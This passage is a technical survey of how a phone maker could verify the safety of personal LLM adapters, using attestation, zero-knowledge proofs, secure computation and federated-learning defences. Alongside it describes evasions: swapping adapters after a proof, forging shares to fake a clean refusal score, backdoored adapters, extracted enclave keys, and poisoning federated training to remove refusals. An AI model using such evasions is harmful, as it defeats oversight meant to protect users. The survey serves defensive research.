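| Item | What can go wrong if the report omits it |
|---|---|
| Base model | The approved program trains and tests the adapter on a different model from the one that answers the owner. |
| Starting adapter | Someone installs a harmful adapter, and the phone adds one properly attested night of training to it. |
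| Training code and settings | The phone trains with an extreme learning rate, or leaves out the refusals that the manufacturer mixes into each night's data. |
| Data filter | Harmful examples that the filter would have dropped reach the training program. |
| Resulting adapter | The approved training runs, but the phone loads another file. |
| Refusal-test score | The training runs exactly as planned and weakens refusals, and the manufacturer doesn't find out. |
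| Adapter in use for an answer | The phone tests one adapter at night and uses another in the morning. |

Goldwasser and colleagues' results imply that the settings should include the random starting values of the matrix A. The test score should come with the hash of the test prompts, because otherwise an owner could substitute 300 easy prompts.

One report doesn't have to contain everything. *PAL\*M*, a system from Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, produces separate reports for preparing data, fine-tuning, evaluation and answering, and a verifier links them by their hashes. Writing h for the hash function, and leaving out details such as the tokenizer, the chain for one night would be roughly:

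- filtering: h(messages) → h(filtered messages)
- training: h(base model), h(old adapter), h(settings), h(filtered messages) → h(new adapter)
- testing: h(base model), h(new adapter), h(test prompts) → score
- answering: h(base model), h(new adapter), h(question) → h(answer)

If the new adapter's hash is the same in the last three reports, the manufacturer knows that the approved program trained and tested the adapter that produced the answer. An attacker could also present one dataset for hashing and another for training. To prevent this, PAL\*M either keeps the whole dataset in protected memory or hashes each record as the training program reads it. One day's messages would easily fit in memory.

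The manufacturer receives hashes instead of messages, but a plain hash of a short message isn't private. Anyone who guesses the message can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes. The phone can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the message before hashing it.

### An approved procedure with bad data

Remote attestation can establish that a phone followed the approved training procedure, but it cannot rule out a bad adapter, because the adapter also depends on the training data. Suppose a stranger sends the phone messages written to corrupt its adapter. If the approved filter misses them, the approved program will train on them, and the chip will sign an accurate report in which every hash matches. The same happens if the owner types in examples of compliance with harmful requests.

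SLAPP also ties each data point to the code that collected it. This makes sense for a temperature sensor, where malware might invent readings. A phone could similarly prove that text came through its genuine messaging app or keyboard, but a stranger's messages and the owner's typing would both pass this check.

The refusal score is probably the most useful item in the report because it concerns what the adapter does. But attestation doesn't remove the limits of the refusal test.

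An attested filter can likewise make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters that Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of unsafe texts in their experiment, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. They also warn that an agent's operator can study an open-source filter to learn how to get around it. They conclude that nobody should advertise proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

### What researchers have built

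No published system attests the training of a language model on a phone. The closest in hardware is Sentinel, a system for federated clients presented in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The training program runs outside the enclave, and code added to it tracks each jump between parts of the program and each use of important values, such as gradients. A recorder inside the enclave stores this information and signs it together with the server's challenge and the client's update. The server combines only updates whose records match the expected course of training.

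The researchers measured the overhead on Raspberry Pi 5 computers, which use a type of processor core also found in phones. Recording added 9–20% to training time and less than 1% to memory use, and the server verified each record in under seven milliseconds. However, the models were small image and text classifiers. If the overhead were similar for the overnight assistant, a three-minute update would take about three and a half minutes.

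Sentinel blocked all the backdoor attacks in the experiments. These attacks tampered with the training run, either by diverting the program to a malicious optimizer or by replacing honest updates with doctored ones. A client that trained correctly on harmful messages would presumably pass, because the recorder checks that the dataset stays unchanged after loading, not whether it was harmless. For personalization, Sentinel has an advantage over defences that reject statistically unusual updates. Those defences can also reject honest clients with unusual data, whereas Sentinel accepts any update from a proper run.

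The table compares the main systems.

| Work | What the system attests | Hardware tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiri and colleagues | A small model's output | Microcontroller | 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07% more time |
| Zhang and colleagues | Federated training of small models | Raspberry Pi 5 | 9–20% more time |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning of models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters | Intel server with an NVIDIA H100 | 0.1–2.3% of total time |
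| Jin and colleagues | Use of a safety filter | Amazon cloud server | 34% more delay on average |

SLAPP, like VECODI, runs on a microcontroller. It covers training, but of models far smaller than a phone assistant.

PAL\*M shows that attestation can add little time to fine-tuning, which takes hours, because hashing everything involved takes at most a couple of minutes. The delay is more noticeable for short tasks. Attesting a single use of Llama-3.1-8B raised the time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because the system had to hash a 15-gigabyte model. Over a longer session, the same hashing accounted for 11% of the time. A phone could hash its base model once and then hash only the adapter when it changes, as long as nothing could alter the base model in between.

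Protected hardware that can hold the model is hard to find. PAL\*M uses a server whose processor and graphics chip both have enclaves. The enclaves that phones use for fingerprints and keys are generally much too small for a model with three billion parameters. A phone would therefore have to train the model outside the enclave, as Sentinel does, and rely on whatever monitors the training.

### Checking a sample of the training steps

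Another way to save protected memory and time is to let untrusted hardware do the training and recheck only some of the steps. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) uses this approach to verify that a company added the privacy protections it promised during training. Ordinary GPUs compute the gradients. An enclave on the server's CPU adds the noise, updates the model, and recomputes randomly chosen steps. This took 4.4–14.9% longer than unverified private training, while training language models entirely inside the enclave took eight to nine times as long.

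In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replay about 1% of updates to check them. For a model with two billion parameters, their method increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. Both systems ran on servers.

If a trainer fakes k steps and the checker independently replays each step with probability q, the chance that replay misses all the fakes is

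(1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 1% and 300 fake steps, the chance of missing them all is 4.9%. Sampling therefore works well for long training runs, but the overnight assistant might take only 30 steps a night. Even if all 30 were fake, replaying 1% of steps would miss them all 74% of the time.

Nothing in ordinary training stops a single update from replacing the whole adapter, so one fake step could be enough to cheat. Ge and colleagues reduce this danger by capping how much each training example can change the model. In their experiments, up to 50 fake steps out of several thousand gave a cheating company little or no benefit, though they don't claim this holds for every possible attack. A phone would also have to cap its updates, or else replay nearly all of them.

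The practical version of Training Witnesses also protects its checker with obfuscated software rather than an enclave. It assumes that the trainer can't copy, imitate or alter that software. This assumption is doubtful for a phone whose owner wants to remove the safeguards, given that someone has already decrypted Apple's safety filters.

Liu and Sharma's method lets a verifier check whether a particular example was in the training data, so the manufacturer could use it to confirm that each night's training included its refusal examples. But the manufacturer might also be able to check whether the owner had written a particular sentence, so the phone should answer such queries only about the manufacturer's own examples.

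### Moving the work to the developer's servers

If a phone can't protect the training, it could send the data to an enclave that can. The phone then becomes the verifier, because its owner wants proof that the manufacturer's server will run only approved code. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system in which the phone makes three checks before it sends any data. It compares the hash of the enclave's program with the published hash, checks the enclave's settings, and confirms that the encryption key came from the enclave.

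Google has developed this approach furthest for federated learning. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, set out the design, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report using it to train models for Google's Android keyboard. It works as follows:

1. An enclave that manages encryption keys gives the phone a public key. The phone checks that this enclave's software is listed in a public log.
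2. The phone also checks an access policy, which lists every program that may ever process the data, and confirms that the policy is in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties them to that policy, and uploads them.
4. The key manager gives the decryption key only to enclaves running a program that the policy allows.
5. Those enclaves process the data and release only the results that the program is written to release.

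Outsiders can read the programs in the log even if they don't own a participating phone. Google can still publish a bad policy, but the design makes it detectable if someone reads it. The new system trained shared keyboard models rather than personal adapters. It trained them faster than the old system did, and the models were more accurate and had stronger privacy guarantees.

Other companies run finished models in a similar way. Daly and colleagues mention Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing, which handle requests too demanding for a phone. These systems differ in their guarantees and in how much outsiders can inspect.

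For the overnight assistant, the phone could upload its encrypted messages, and an enclave could train the adapter, test it, search its weights for warning signs, and return it encrypted to the owner. The manufacturer might receive only a pass or a fail. This comes close to full inspection, since the same tests run on the same weights, but code does the inspecting and no person sees the data. Google already uses a language model to inspect private data this way. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Gemma model inside an enclave that sorts transcripts from a recording app by topic, with only anonymised totals leaving the enclave.

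The tests can also stay secret. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) load an encrypted model and an encrypted safety test into an enclave, so the model's provider can't see the prompts and the tester can't see the weights. The enclave signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test, and later answers come with proof that they were produced by the model with that score. An owner therefore couldn't train an adapter specifically to pass the test, as they might if the prompts were on the phone.

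Their prototype was slow because it ran on an ordinary processor. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote 1.84 tokens a second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. At those rates, 300 answers of 60 tokens would take 2.7 hours and cost about a dollar for each adapter. A graphics chip without an enclave would do the same work in a minute and a half for about two cents. The researchers expect that graphics chips with enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, which would bring the test to around ten cents a night. That would still be expensive across millions of phones, but the manufacturer could test less often or use a smaller model.

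A manufacturer could also use an enclave to ask questions about the owner's data. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that examines private material in an enclave and gives only yes-or-no answers. The manufacturer might ask whether a night's messages contained an attempt to weaken refusals. But the messages could include instructions meant to mislead the auditor, and enough yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot about a person. The access policy would have to set the questions in advance.

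Server enclaves protect the training and the test, but the owner's phone still determines which adapter it loads. A locked phone could accept only adapters that the enclave has signed, but an owner who has altered the phone's software could load an unsigned one. To prove which adapter produced each answer, the manufacturer would have to run the assistant on its servers too, and the owner could no longer use it offline.

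### Physical attacks on enclaves

All these guarantees depend on the chip keeping its keys secret. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a current server can break this assumption with less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that had a fully trusted, up-to-date status. An attacker with those keys can sign a report claiming that approved code ran in an enclave when it ran without protection. On AMD servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

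Intel and AMD do not promise that their enclaves will stop physical attacks. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against exactly this threat. That objection seems right for a customer who uses an enclave to avoid trusting the server's owner. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it can't fix the memory encryption in its current chips with an update. Some services now check that a chip is in a secure data centre, or accept reports only from specific chips they know are in one.

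Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware works as promised or the company operating the system remains uncompromised. Physical attacks weaken the hardware safeguard, so with server-side personalization the phone's owner has to trust whoever runs the data centre more than the enclave design implies. The company's own security still helps, because employees would have to tamper with guarded machines, which is much harder to do unnoticed than reading a log file.

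A phone's owner has physical access to it and may be the person the manufacturer is trying to check. The owner can work on the phone at home for as long as it takes, and the manufacturer can't move it to a secure building. Chuang and colleagues attacked server chips, so their results don't show that the same method works on phones. But SLAPP, VECODI, PAL\*M and EVOLVE all exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, and Sentinel has no direct defence against them. A manufacturer therefore can't cite these systems as evidence that attestation will hold against a skilled and determined owner.

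Attestation would still be useful to most owners, who will never attempt anything like this. If a bug skipped the refusal test, the report would lack a valid score, and if a jealous partner swapped the adapter, its hash would no longer match.

The manufacturer also has to plan for a skilled attacker who sells access to others. Someone who extracted one phone's key might use it to sign false reports for thousands of owners who could never have extracted a key themselves. The manufacturer could limit the damage by registering each key to a single phone and rejecting any key that suddenly signs for many adapters. These measures would not detect an owner who used an extracted key only for their own phone. Proofs that need no trusted hardware would not depend on the chip's key, but they require far more computation.

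## Zero-knowledge proofs and secure computation for hidden adapters

Unlike attestation, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a secret key in the phone's chip. The phone would send the manufacturer a proof of a statement about the adapter, and the manufacturer could check it without seeing the adapter or trusting the phone's software. Even an owner who had replaced all of that software couldn't construct a convincing proof of a false statement. The difficulty is finding a statement that is informative about safety and that a phone has the resources to prove.

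### Commitments and constraints

The phone first fixes which adapter its proofs will cover by computing a commitment, a short string derived from the adapter's weights and a secret random number. A commitment is binding if the owner can't later claim that it stood for different weights, and hiding if the manufacturer can't learn the weights from it. Proof systems for models mostly use polynomial commitments, which treat the weights as values of a polynomial. The manufacturer can ask for the polynomial's value at one point, and the phone can prove that its answer is correct while keeping the weights hidden.

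The phone also has to express the model's computation in a form that a proof system can handle. Most systems allow only addition and multiplication of whole numbers modulo a large prime. The phone therefore rounds each weight to a fixed number of binary places and scales it up, so that with 16 places 0.5 becomes 32,768. Each step of the computation becomes an equation, called a constraint. If the model multiplies a by b to get c, the constraint is

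c − ab = 0

The proof shows that the phone knows hidden values that satisfy every constraint and match the commitment.

Checking billions of constraints separately would take too long, so the proof system combines them into polynomials and checks those at random points. This works because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. VeriLoRA, a proof system for adapter training (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025; originally named *zkLoRA*), draws its random points from about 2²⁵⁴ possible numbers, so a false claim that two polynomials of degree 100 are equal would pass a check at one point less than once in 10⁷⁴ tries.

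A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and the phone follows the method, the manufacturer accepts the proof.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no phone with realistic computing power can get a proof accepted, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the manufacturer learns only that the statement is true. Formally, someone who had never seen the adapter could simulate messages that the manufacturer couldn't tell from the real ones.

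### The cost of non-linear steps

Matrix products fit this form well, but other parts of a transformer do not. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, needs exponentials and a division. Even rounding is awkward, because multiplying two numbers with 16 binary places gives a result with 32, and dropping the extra 16 is neither an addition nor a multiplication.

The usual solution is a public lookup table. The phone proves that each pair of input and output appears in the table, without revealing which entry it used. A single table for every possible softmax input would need about 10²⁴ entries, which is far too many. VeriLoRA instead splits each input into five digits, looks up each digit in a table of 65,536 entries, and multiplies the results, using the fact that eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃ × eᵇ.

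Training is harder to prove because the proof must also cover the derivative of every non-linear function and the optimizer's update at every step. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early proofs of training covered only simple models. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression model, a basic classifier, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Ordinary training took about one second. The proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds of checks on the data, which a later proof for another model could reuse.

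The 518- to 4,200-fold overhead that Chantasantitam and colleagues cite in favour of hardware attestation comes from these measurements. Part of it is due to the proof system's unusual arithmetic, since training with that arithmetic took 11.5 seconds even without a proof. If the same ratios held for the overnight assistant's three-minute update, the phone would need between 26 hours and almost nine days to prove one night's training. Logistic regression is a poor guide to language models, though, and there are now direct measurements of LoRA training from two newer systems.

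### Proving that the approved training produced the adapter

The phone might prove that it trained the committed adapter with the approved procedure on the approved base model. With VeriLoRA, it would commit to the model's weights, the adapter matrices A and B, and the intermediate values of the computation. The proof then covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update to A and B.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also ties the proof to the data and settings. Before training, the trainer commits to every example, the base model's hash, and a manifest that fixes the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the adapter's rank. Each step's proof shows that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the manifest. The system then folds these proofs into one short proof for the whole run. The proof correctly failed when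 the researchers raised the learning rate or changed an optimizer setting partway through.

| Work | What the proof covers | Proving time | Size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, full training run | 518 s, plus 3,690 s of data checks | Under 350 MB | About 27 s |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step on one example, models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments | 1.9–3.7 s |
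| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step, model size not given | 16.8–31.2 s | About 220 KB, or 4.1 MB for a full run | 7.6 ms, or 181 ms for a full run |

A phone can't produce proofs like VeriLoRA's today. For a model with three billion parameters, the proof and commitments took 278 seconds per example on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, 40 records each night would take the A100 just over three hours, and the phone would have to upload 5.4 gigabytes of commitments. The A100 had 80 gigabytes of memory, while an iPhone app can use about six.

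The times for Verifiable Fine-Tuning look much better. Thirty steps at the lower adapter rank would take about eight minutes, although on a server and with 23.6 gigabytes of memory. But the paper doesn't give the size of the base model, so nobody can tell whether these times would apply to a phone assistant. Its scaling estimate also counts the adapter's weights and the attention steps but omits the frozen matrices, which every training step has to pass through, so VeriLoRA's figures are the safer guide.

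Proving times have fallen quickly, however. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that the classifier had 10 million parameters. A year later, VeriLoRA took under five minutes on a model 300 times as large, though for one example instead of a batch.

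Even a proof of training that took little compute would provide little evidence of safety because, like attestation, it can't rule out harmful training data. *ZKBoost* (2026), which concerns proofs for decision-tree models, defines soundness to mean that the prover must know some dataset from which the approved procedure produces the model.

Rules about the data close part of this gap. Akgül and colleagues' system can prove that a category of data, such as medical examples, stayed under a set share of the training data. A manufacturer could similarly require each night's training to include a minimum number of its own refusal examples. But limits on harmful examples depend on labels, and an owner who commits to the data could label a harmful example as ordinary conversation.

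### Proving that the adapter is small

A much cheaper statement is that the adapter's weights stay within a fixed limit. Suppose the squares of all the entries of A add up to at most α², and those of B to at most β². For any input x, the adapter's contribution to the matrix's output then satisfies

‖BAx‖ ≤ αβ‖x‖

Adding up squares takes only additions and multiplications. To prove that the total is within the limit, the phone subtracts it from α² and shows that the remainder t isn't negative by writing t in binary as b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ and so on, up to a fixed number of bits. The constraint b(b − 1) = 0 forces each bit to be 0 or 1. If the total were over the limit, t would wrap around to a number too large to fit in those bits.

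The size proof takes about one multiplication per adapter weight, or 17.4 million for one of the personal adapters that Chen and colleagues trained, while running a model with three billion parameters takes about three billion multiplications per token. A phone could plausibly produce the size proof overnight, and some federated systems already use similar proofs to reject oversized updates.

The limit alone is weak evidence of safety, because it restricts how far the adapter moves the model but not in which direction. Li and colleagues found that the effect of steering vectors on refusals depended largely on their direction. An adapter that removes refusals could easily be no larger than one that has learned the owner's writing style, and a dishonest owner could search for the least safe adapter within the limit.

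Proving that a hidden adapter stays within a limit is far more useful if the manufacturer has tested everything inside that limit. If the owner's personal code consists of eight numbers, the phone could use eight very small proofs to show that each number lies in its tested interval. The manufacturer would then learn that its worst-case test covers the owner's code without learning the code itself. A dishonest owner could still pick the worst code in the range, but the manufacturer would already have searched for it.

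### Proving that the model refuses test prompts

zkLLMPoT comes closest to replacing the manufacturer's own behavioural test. Liang and colleagues leave the training out of the proof altogether and prove how the finished model scores on chosen text. For the overnight assistant, the exchange would be:

1. The manufacturer chooses the scoring rule, for example how probable the model makes a refusal.
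2. The phone commits to the adapted model.
3. The manufacturer chooses the test prompts and sends them.
4. The phone runs the committed model on the prompts and proves that the score is correct.

The phone commits first so that its owner can't train the adapter for those prompts. The prompts would have to be new each night, as with the phone's own refusal test.

The researchers measured the main operations of a transformer on text of 512 tokens. Generating a proof of these operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took under half a second. Proving 300 prompts separately would take about three and a half to five hours for the smaller models, even on hardware far more powerful than a phone. These times cover only the operations measured, so a full proof would probably take longer.

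The score also differs from an ordinary refusal test because it measures the probability of a refusal that the manufacturer wrote in advance, not the answers the model gives. A model could assign that refusal a high probability and still occasionally comply. If the proof covered the model's answers, 300 refusals would support the same 1% bound on the failure rate as full inspection, under the same assumptions about the prompts. A dishonest owner could still use a password-triggered adapter, which full inspection would miss too.

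### Running another adapter after the proof

All these proofs concern the adapter the owner committed to. They don't show which adapter the assistant uses, so an owner can commit to a harmless one, prove whatever the manufacturer asks about it, and then load a different one.

The phone could in principle attach a proof to every answer, showing that the committed adapter produced it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needed up to 15 minutes of extra work for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model, which is too slow for a usable assistant. The phone's owner, who reads the answers, also has no reason to reject one that lacks a proof.

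A proof for each answer would be useful only when another party receives the output, such as an online service that accepts actions from the assistant. Otherwise, the phone's software has to refuse any adapter without a valid proof, so the manufacturer must again trust a locked phone.

Zero-knowledge proofs are most valuable against an owner who has altered the phone's software, because attestation and local checks are weakest on such a phone. But that owner can also most easily switch adapters after producing the proof. For other owners, the phone's own refusal test gives the manufacturer similar information with much less computation.

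### Checking stored records instead

Repeating the training and comparing the results also avoids the computation that proofs require. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a trusted auditor who does this. On the logistic regression task of Garg and colleagues, training and auditing took seven seconds. But the auditor has to see the training data, which on-device personalization is meant to prevent.

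In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin and colleagues present AFTUNE, a system for companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model. AFTUNE divides the training run into a grid of blocks, each covering a group of layers and a group of training steps. At the edges of each block, the provider stores the values passing between layers, the weights and the optimizer's state, and sends the customer their hashes. After training, the customer picks some blocks, and an enclave recomputes them and compares the results with the provider's records.

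Recording added 18–36% to training time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 11–28% for a 14-billion-parameter one. This is far less than the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof, but the records took up 131 to 304 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples. Recomputing one block in the enclave took between 21 seconds and two minutes.

An audit's chance of catching cheating depends on how widely the cheating is spread. If a provider skips half the training steps, checking 5% of blocks catches it 99.3% of the time. If it alters a fifth of the model's weights in a single step, checking 30% of blocks catches it only about half the time. The enclave also has to tolerate small rounding differences between chips. When the model's answers used a low-precision number format, harmful changes could fall within that tolerance and go undetected, so the researchers recommend at least 32-bit numbers for checking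 answers.

AFTUNE is a worse fit for the overnight assistant than these overheads suggest. In its intended use, the customer supplies the data and suspects the provider, so if the provider changes the data, the hashes won't match. On a phone, the person under suspicion supplies the data, so harmful messages would match their hashes and pass the audit. The check also needs an enclave, which on a phone would be in that person's possession.

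### Computing on weights that nobody reveals

The manufacturer might also want to run a test without revealing the test prompts. Secure two-party computation would allow this, because it lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. The phone would supply the adapter, the manufacturer would supply the prompts, and both would learn only the number of failures.

A common method splits every number into random shares. Working modulo 100, the phone could split the number 7 into 63 and 44, keep one and send the other. Either share alone looks random, but together they add up to 107, which is 7 modulo 100. Each party can add shared numbers by adding its own shares. To multiply shared numbers x and y, the parties use shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c, prepared in advance. They reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and calculate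 shares of

xy = c + db + ea + de

Each multiplication of hidden numbers therefore requires a message, and a comparison requires several rounds of messages. Non-linear steps add a lot of overhead here too, though mostly in communication.

Homomorphic encryption needs much less back-and-forth. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The phone could encrypt its adapter and send it to the manufacturer, whose server would run the test and return an encrypted score. But only the phone has the key, so an owner could decrypt the score and report a better one. The phone would need to prove that it had decrypted the score correctly.

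*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Rho and colleagues in which a server trains an adapter that stays encrypted under the data owner's key. That could move training off the phone, but it would give the manufacturer no more information about the adapter than before.

### VeilTune

VeilTune shows the overhead of full training under secure two-party computation. A data owner has labelled examples, a service provider has the adapter, and each wants to keep what it has private from the other. The data owner runs the lower layers of the public base model alone. The two parties then compute the upper layers, the backward pass and the optimizer's update on secret shares. Only the provider receives the finished adapter.

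Xie and colleagues hide all intermediate results because these can reveal the adapter. In earlier protocols, the data owner saw internal activations during training. Using activations from one batch of 32 examples, the researchers built a copy that agreed with the provider's adapter on 99.2% of test inputs. A copy built from output scores alone agreed on about 94%, which is less impressive because a model trained without any leaked information agreed on up to 92% in three of the four tasks.

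A manufacturer that received an adapted model's raw outputs on its test prompts might be able to reconstruct part of the personal adapter, so a private test should release only the final count.

The main experiment trained RoBERTa-large, an older model with about 355 million parameters, to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. It used 32 examples and reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for ordinary training. Training took 2.5 hours on a fast local network and 27.7 hours on a simulated internet connection of 200 megabits per second. Each party exchanged 3.9 terabytes of data. Training on Yelp reviews, which average 100 tokens instead of 17, required 20.5 terabytes and more than five days.

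To send fewer messages, each party rounds its own share after a multiplication, which occasionally produces an enormous error. VeilTune detects and discards the steps with such errors without either party learning which ones. It discarded about a tenth of the steps for the film sentences and half for the Yelp reviews, with little loss of accuracy.

These overheads rule out nightly training of a three-billion-parameter assistant. The roles also differ, since a phone's owner has both the data and the adapter and doesn't need a partner to train it. Joint computation makes more sense for a test with secret prompts, which needs no backward pass, but VeilTune's experiments don't cover such a test.

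### An owner who doesn't follow the protocol

VeilTune's privacy guarantee assumes that both parties are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. It also relies on a third party to supply the random numbers for multiplication without colluding with either side.

The assumption is reasonable for two companies with a contract and a shared interest in a working model. It fails for an owner who wants the safeguards gone, because that owner wants to change the result. Suppose the assistant failed 12 of the 300 tests, and the phone and manufacturer hold shares of 70 and 42, which add up to 12 modulo 100. A phone that waits for the manufacturer to reveal 42 can answer with 58 instead of 70. The shares then add up to 0 modulo 100, and the manufacturer concludes that the assistant passed every test. The manufacturer has no reason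 to suspect the 58, because it is as plausible a random share as 70.

Some protocols detect altered shares, though they add overhead. But as Xie and colleagues note, even a party that follows the protocol can choose its own inputs. An owner could therefore enter an adapter full of zeros, and the test would cover only the base model. zkLLMPoT's assumptions suit this case better, because they allow for a trainer who cheats and require only the auditor to follow the rules. However, it too can test only the adapter the owner commits to.

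## Loss of safety in federated instruction tuning

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can help a manufacturer learn about an adapter that stays on one phone. In federated training, many phones contribute to one shared adapter, which the manufacturer holds. It can run its refusal test on the combined model and repair or discard a bad one. But it can't read the messages the phones trained on, and with some protocols it can't see any single phone's update either, so it may find that refusals have weakened without being able to tell which phones caused it. If each phone then keeps training its own copy of the shared adapter, the manufacturer's test covers only the version the phones started from.

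Most research on this risk concerns instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good answers.

### Three hostile clients out of ten

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, were the first to show that a few hostile clients can compromise the safety of a model trained this way. They started from the pretrained Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, and gave each of ten clients 500 examples. Seven clients had real conversations between people and chatbots, while the other three had harmful requests paired with answers that complied. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients at random, each trained a LoRA adapter for ten steps, and the server averaged the results.

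The researchers then gave the combined model a standard set of harmful requests, and a language model called MD-Judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The share of safe answers fell from 66% without the attack to 26% with it, and to 11% when another language model had written the hostile examples. In simulations with 50 and 100 clients, 30% of them hostile, the share fell from about 55% to about 10%.

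The model's score for ordinary conversation fell only slightly, from 4.19 to 4.14 out of 10, so a developer who tracked only conversation quality would have missed the attack. A refusal test would have caught it, since a few dozen prompts are enough to detect a fall of 40 percentage points.

The starting model had no safety training, so it rarely refused requests. It presumably learned to refuse some from the honest conversations, in which chatbots sometimes decline requests, and the hostile examples counteracted this. A phone's base model would already refuse some requests, but fine-tuning easily removes that behavior too, as Hossain and colleagues found with all 21 of their models.

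Ye and colleagues also tried six defences from earlier work on federated learning, most of which compare the clients' updates and exclude the unusual ones or give them less weight. Krum, for example, selects the update closest to the others. The median rule takes the middle value for each weight instead of the average, so if three phones return 0.52, 0.46 and 0.54, the shared weight becomes 0.52. The best of the six defences raised the share of safe answers from 26% to 28%. Across four combinations of honest and hostile data, the largest gain was about five percentage points.

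The set-up made it difficult for these defences to work. Each round had only three updates to compare, and in about 18% of rounds at least two of the three selected clients would have been hostile, so a defence that relies on the majority would have favoured the attackers' updates.

### Repairing the combined model

What did work was a repair that ignored the individual updates. After the last round, the server fine-tuned the combined adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mixture of harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. Ye and colleagues compared three sources for these examples:

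| Source of the examples | Answers judged safe | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 26% | 4.14 |
| An existing dataset | 44% | 4.11 |
| Another language model | 84% | 4.23 |
| The damaged model itself | 73% | 3.73 |

To get the damaged model to refuse, the server added a note to each harmful request saying that the request was dangerous and asking for a safe response.

The 84% is well above the 66% that the model reached without an attack. In a separate experiment without hostile clients, the same repair raised the score from 43% to 75%. A developer therefore doesn't need to detect an attack before realigning the model, and should probably realign it every time. Realignment also needs only the combined model, so it works even when the server can't see individual updates.

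The loss of safety matters more for phones than for the companies that many of these studies consider. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) notes that research on federated alignment typically assumes that the clients do the safety training. In its own experiments, 15 of each client's 500 examples (3%) were safety examples. Phone owners don't write refusals for their assistants to learn from, so the training may contain none unless the manufacturer adds some on the phone or on the server.

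Server-side realignment has two weaknesses. The repair examples are ordinary harmful requests, so they might not remove a backdoor with a secret trigger. The refusals it restores are also no more robust than any others, and further training on a phone could remove them again.

### Why honest and hostile updates looked alike

An honest client's examples about cooking and a hostile client's examples about something dangerous both train the model to answer questions directly and in detail. Ye and colleagues argue that the two kinds of client therefore push the weights in similar directions, so defences that compare updates cannot tell them apart.

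They checked this in a federation with three sources of honest data and two of hostile data, each used by two clients. For every pair of updates u and v they computed the cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The hostile clients did not form a cluster. Krum gave no weight to two of the honest clients.

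This doesn't mean that the updates contained no sign of the attack. Suppose that each update had just two numbers, a large one that depends on the subject of the client's data and a small one that depends on whether the data teach the model to comply with harmful requests:

- honest client, cooking: (8, 1)
- honest client, programming: (−6, 1)
- hostile client A: (7, −1)
- hostile client B: (−7, −1)

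The cosine between the cooking update and hostile client A's is 0.96, while the cosine between the two honest updates is −0.96. A server that grouped clients by overall similarity would therefore put the cooking client with an attacker. The small number separates honest from hostile clients perfectly, but only if the server already knows to check it.

### A probe trained on labelled updates

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated a federation before the real training began. Half of the simulated clients were hostile, and each recorded update was labelled by the kind of client that produced it. They then fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of update apart.

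The probe reads the changes to the B matrices in the model's first layer. It puts them into one long list x, scales the list to length one, and computes

s = σ(a · x/‖x‖ + c)

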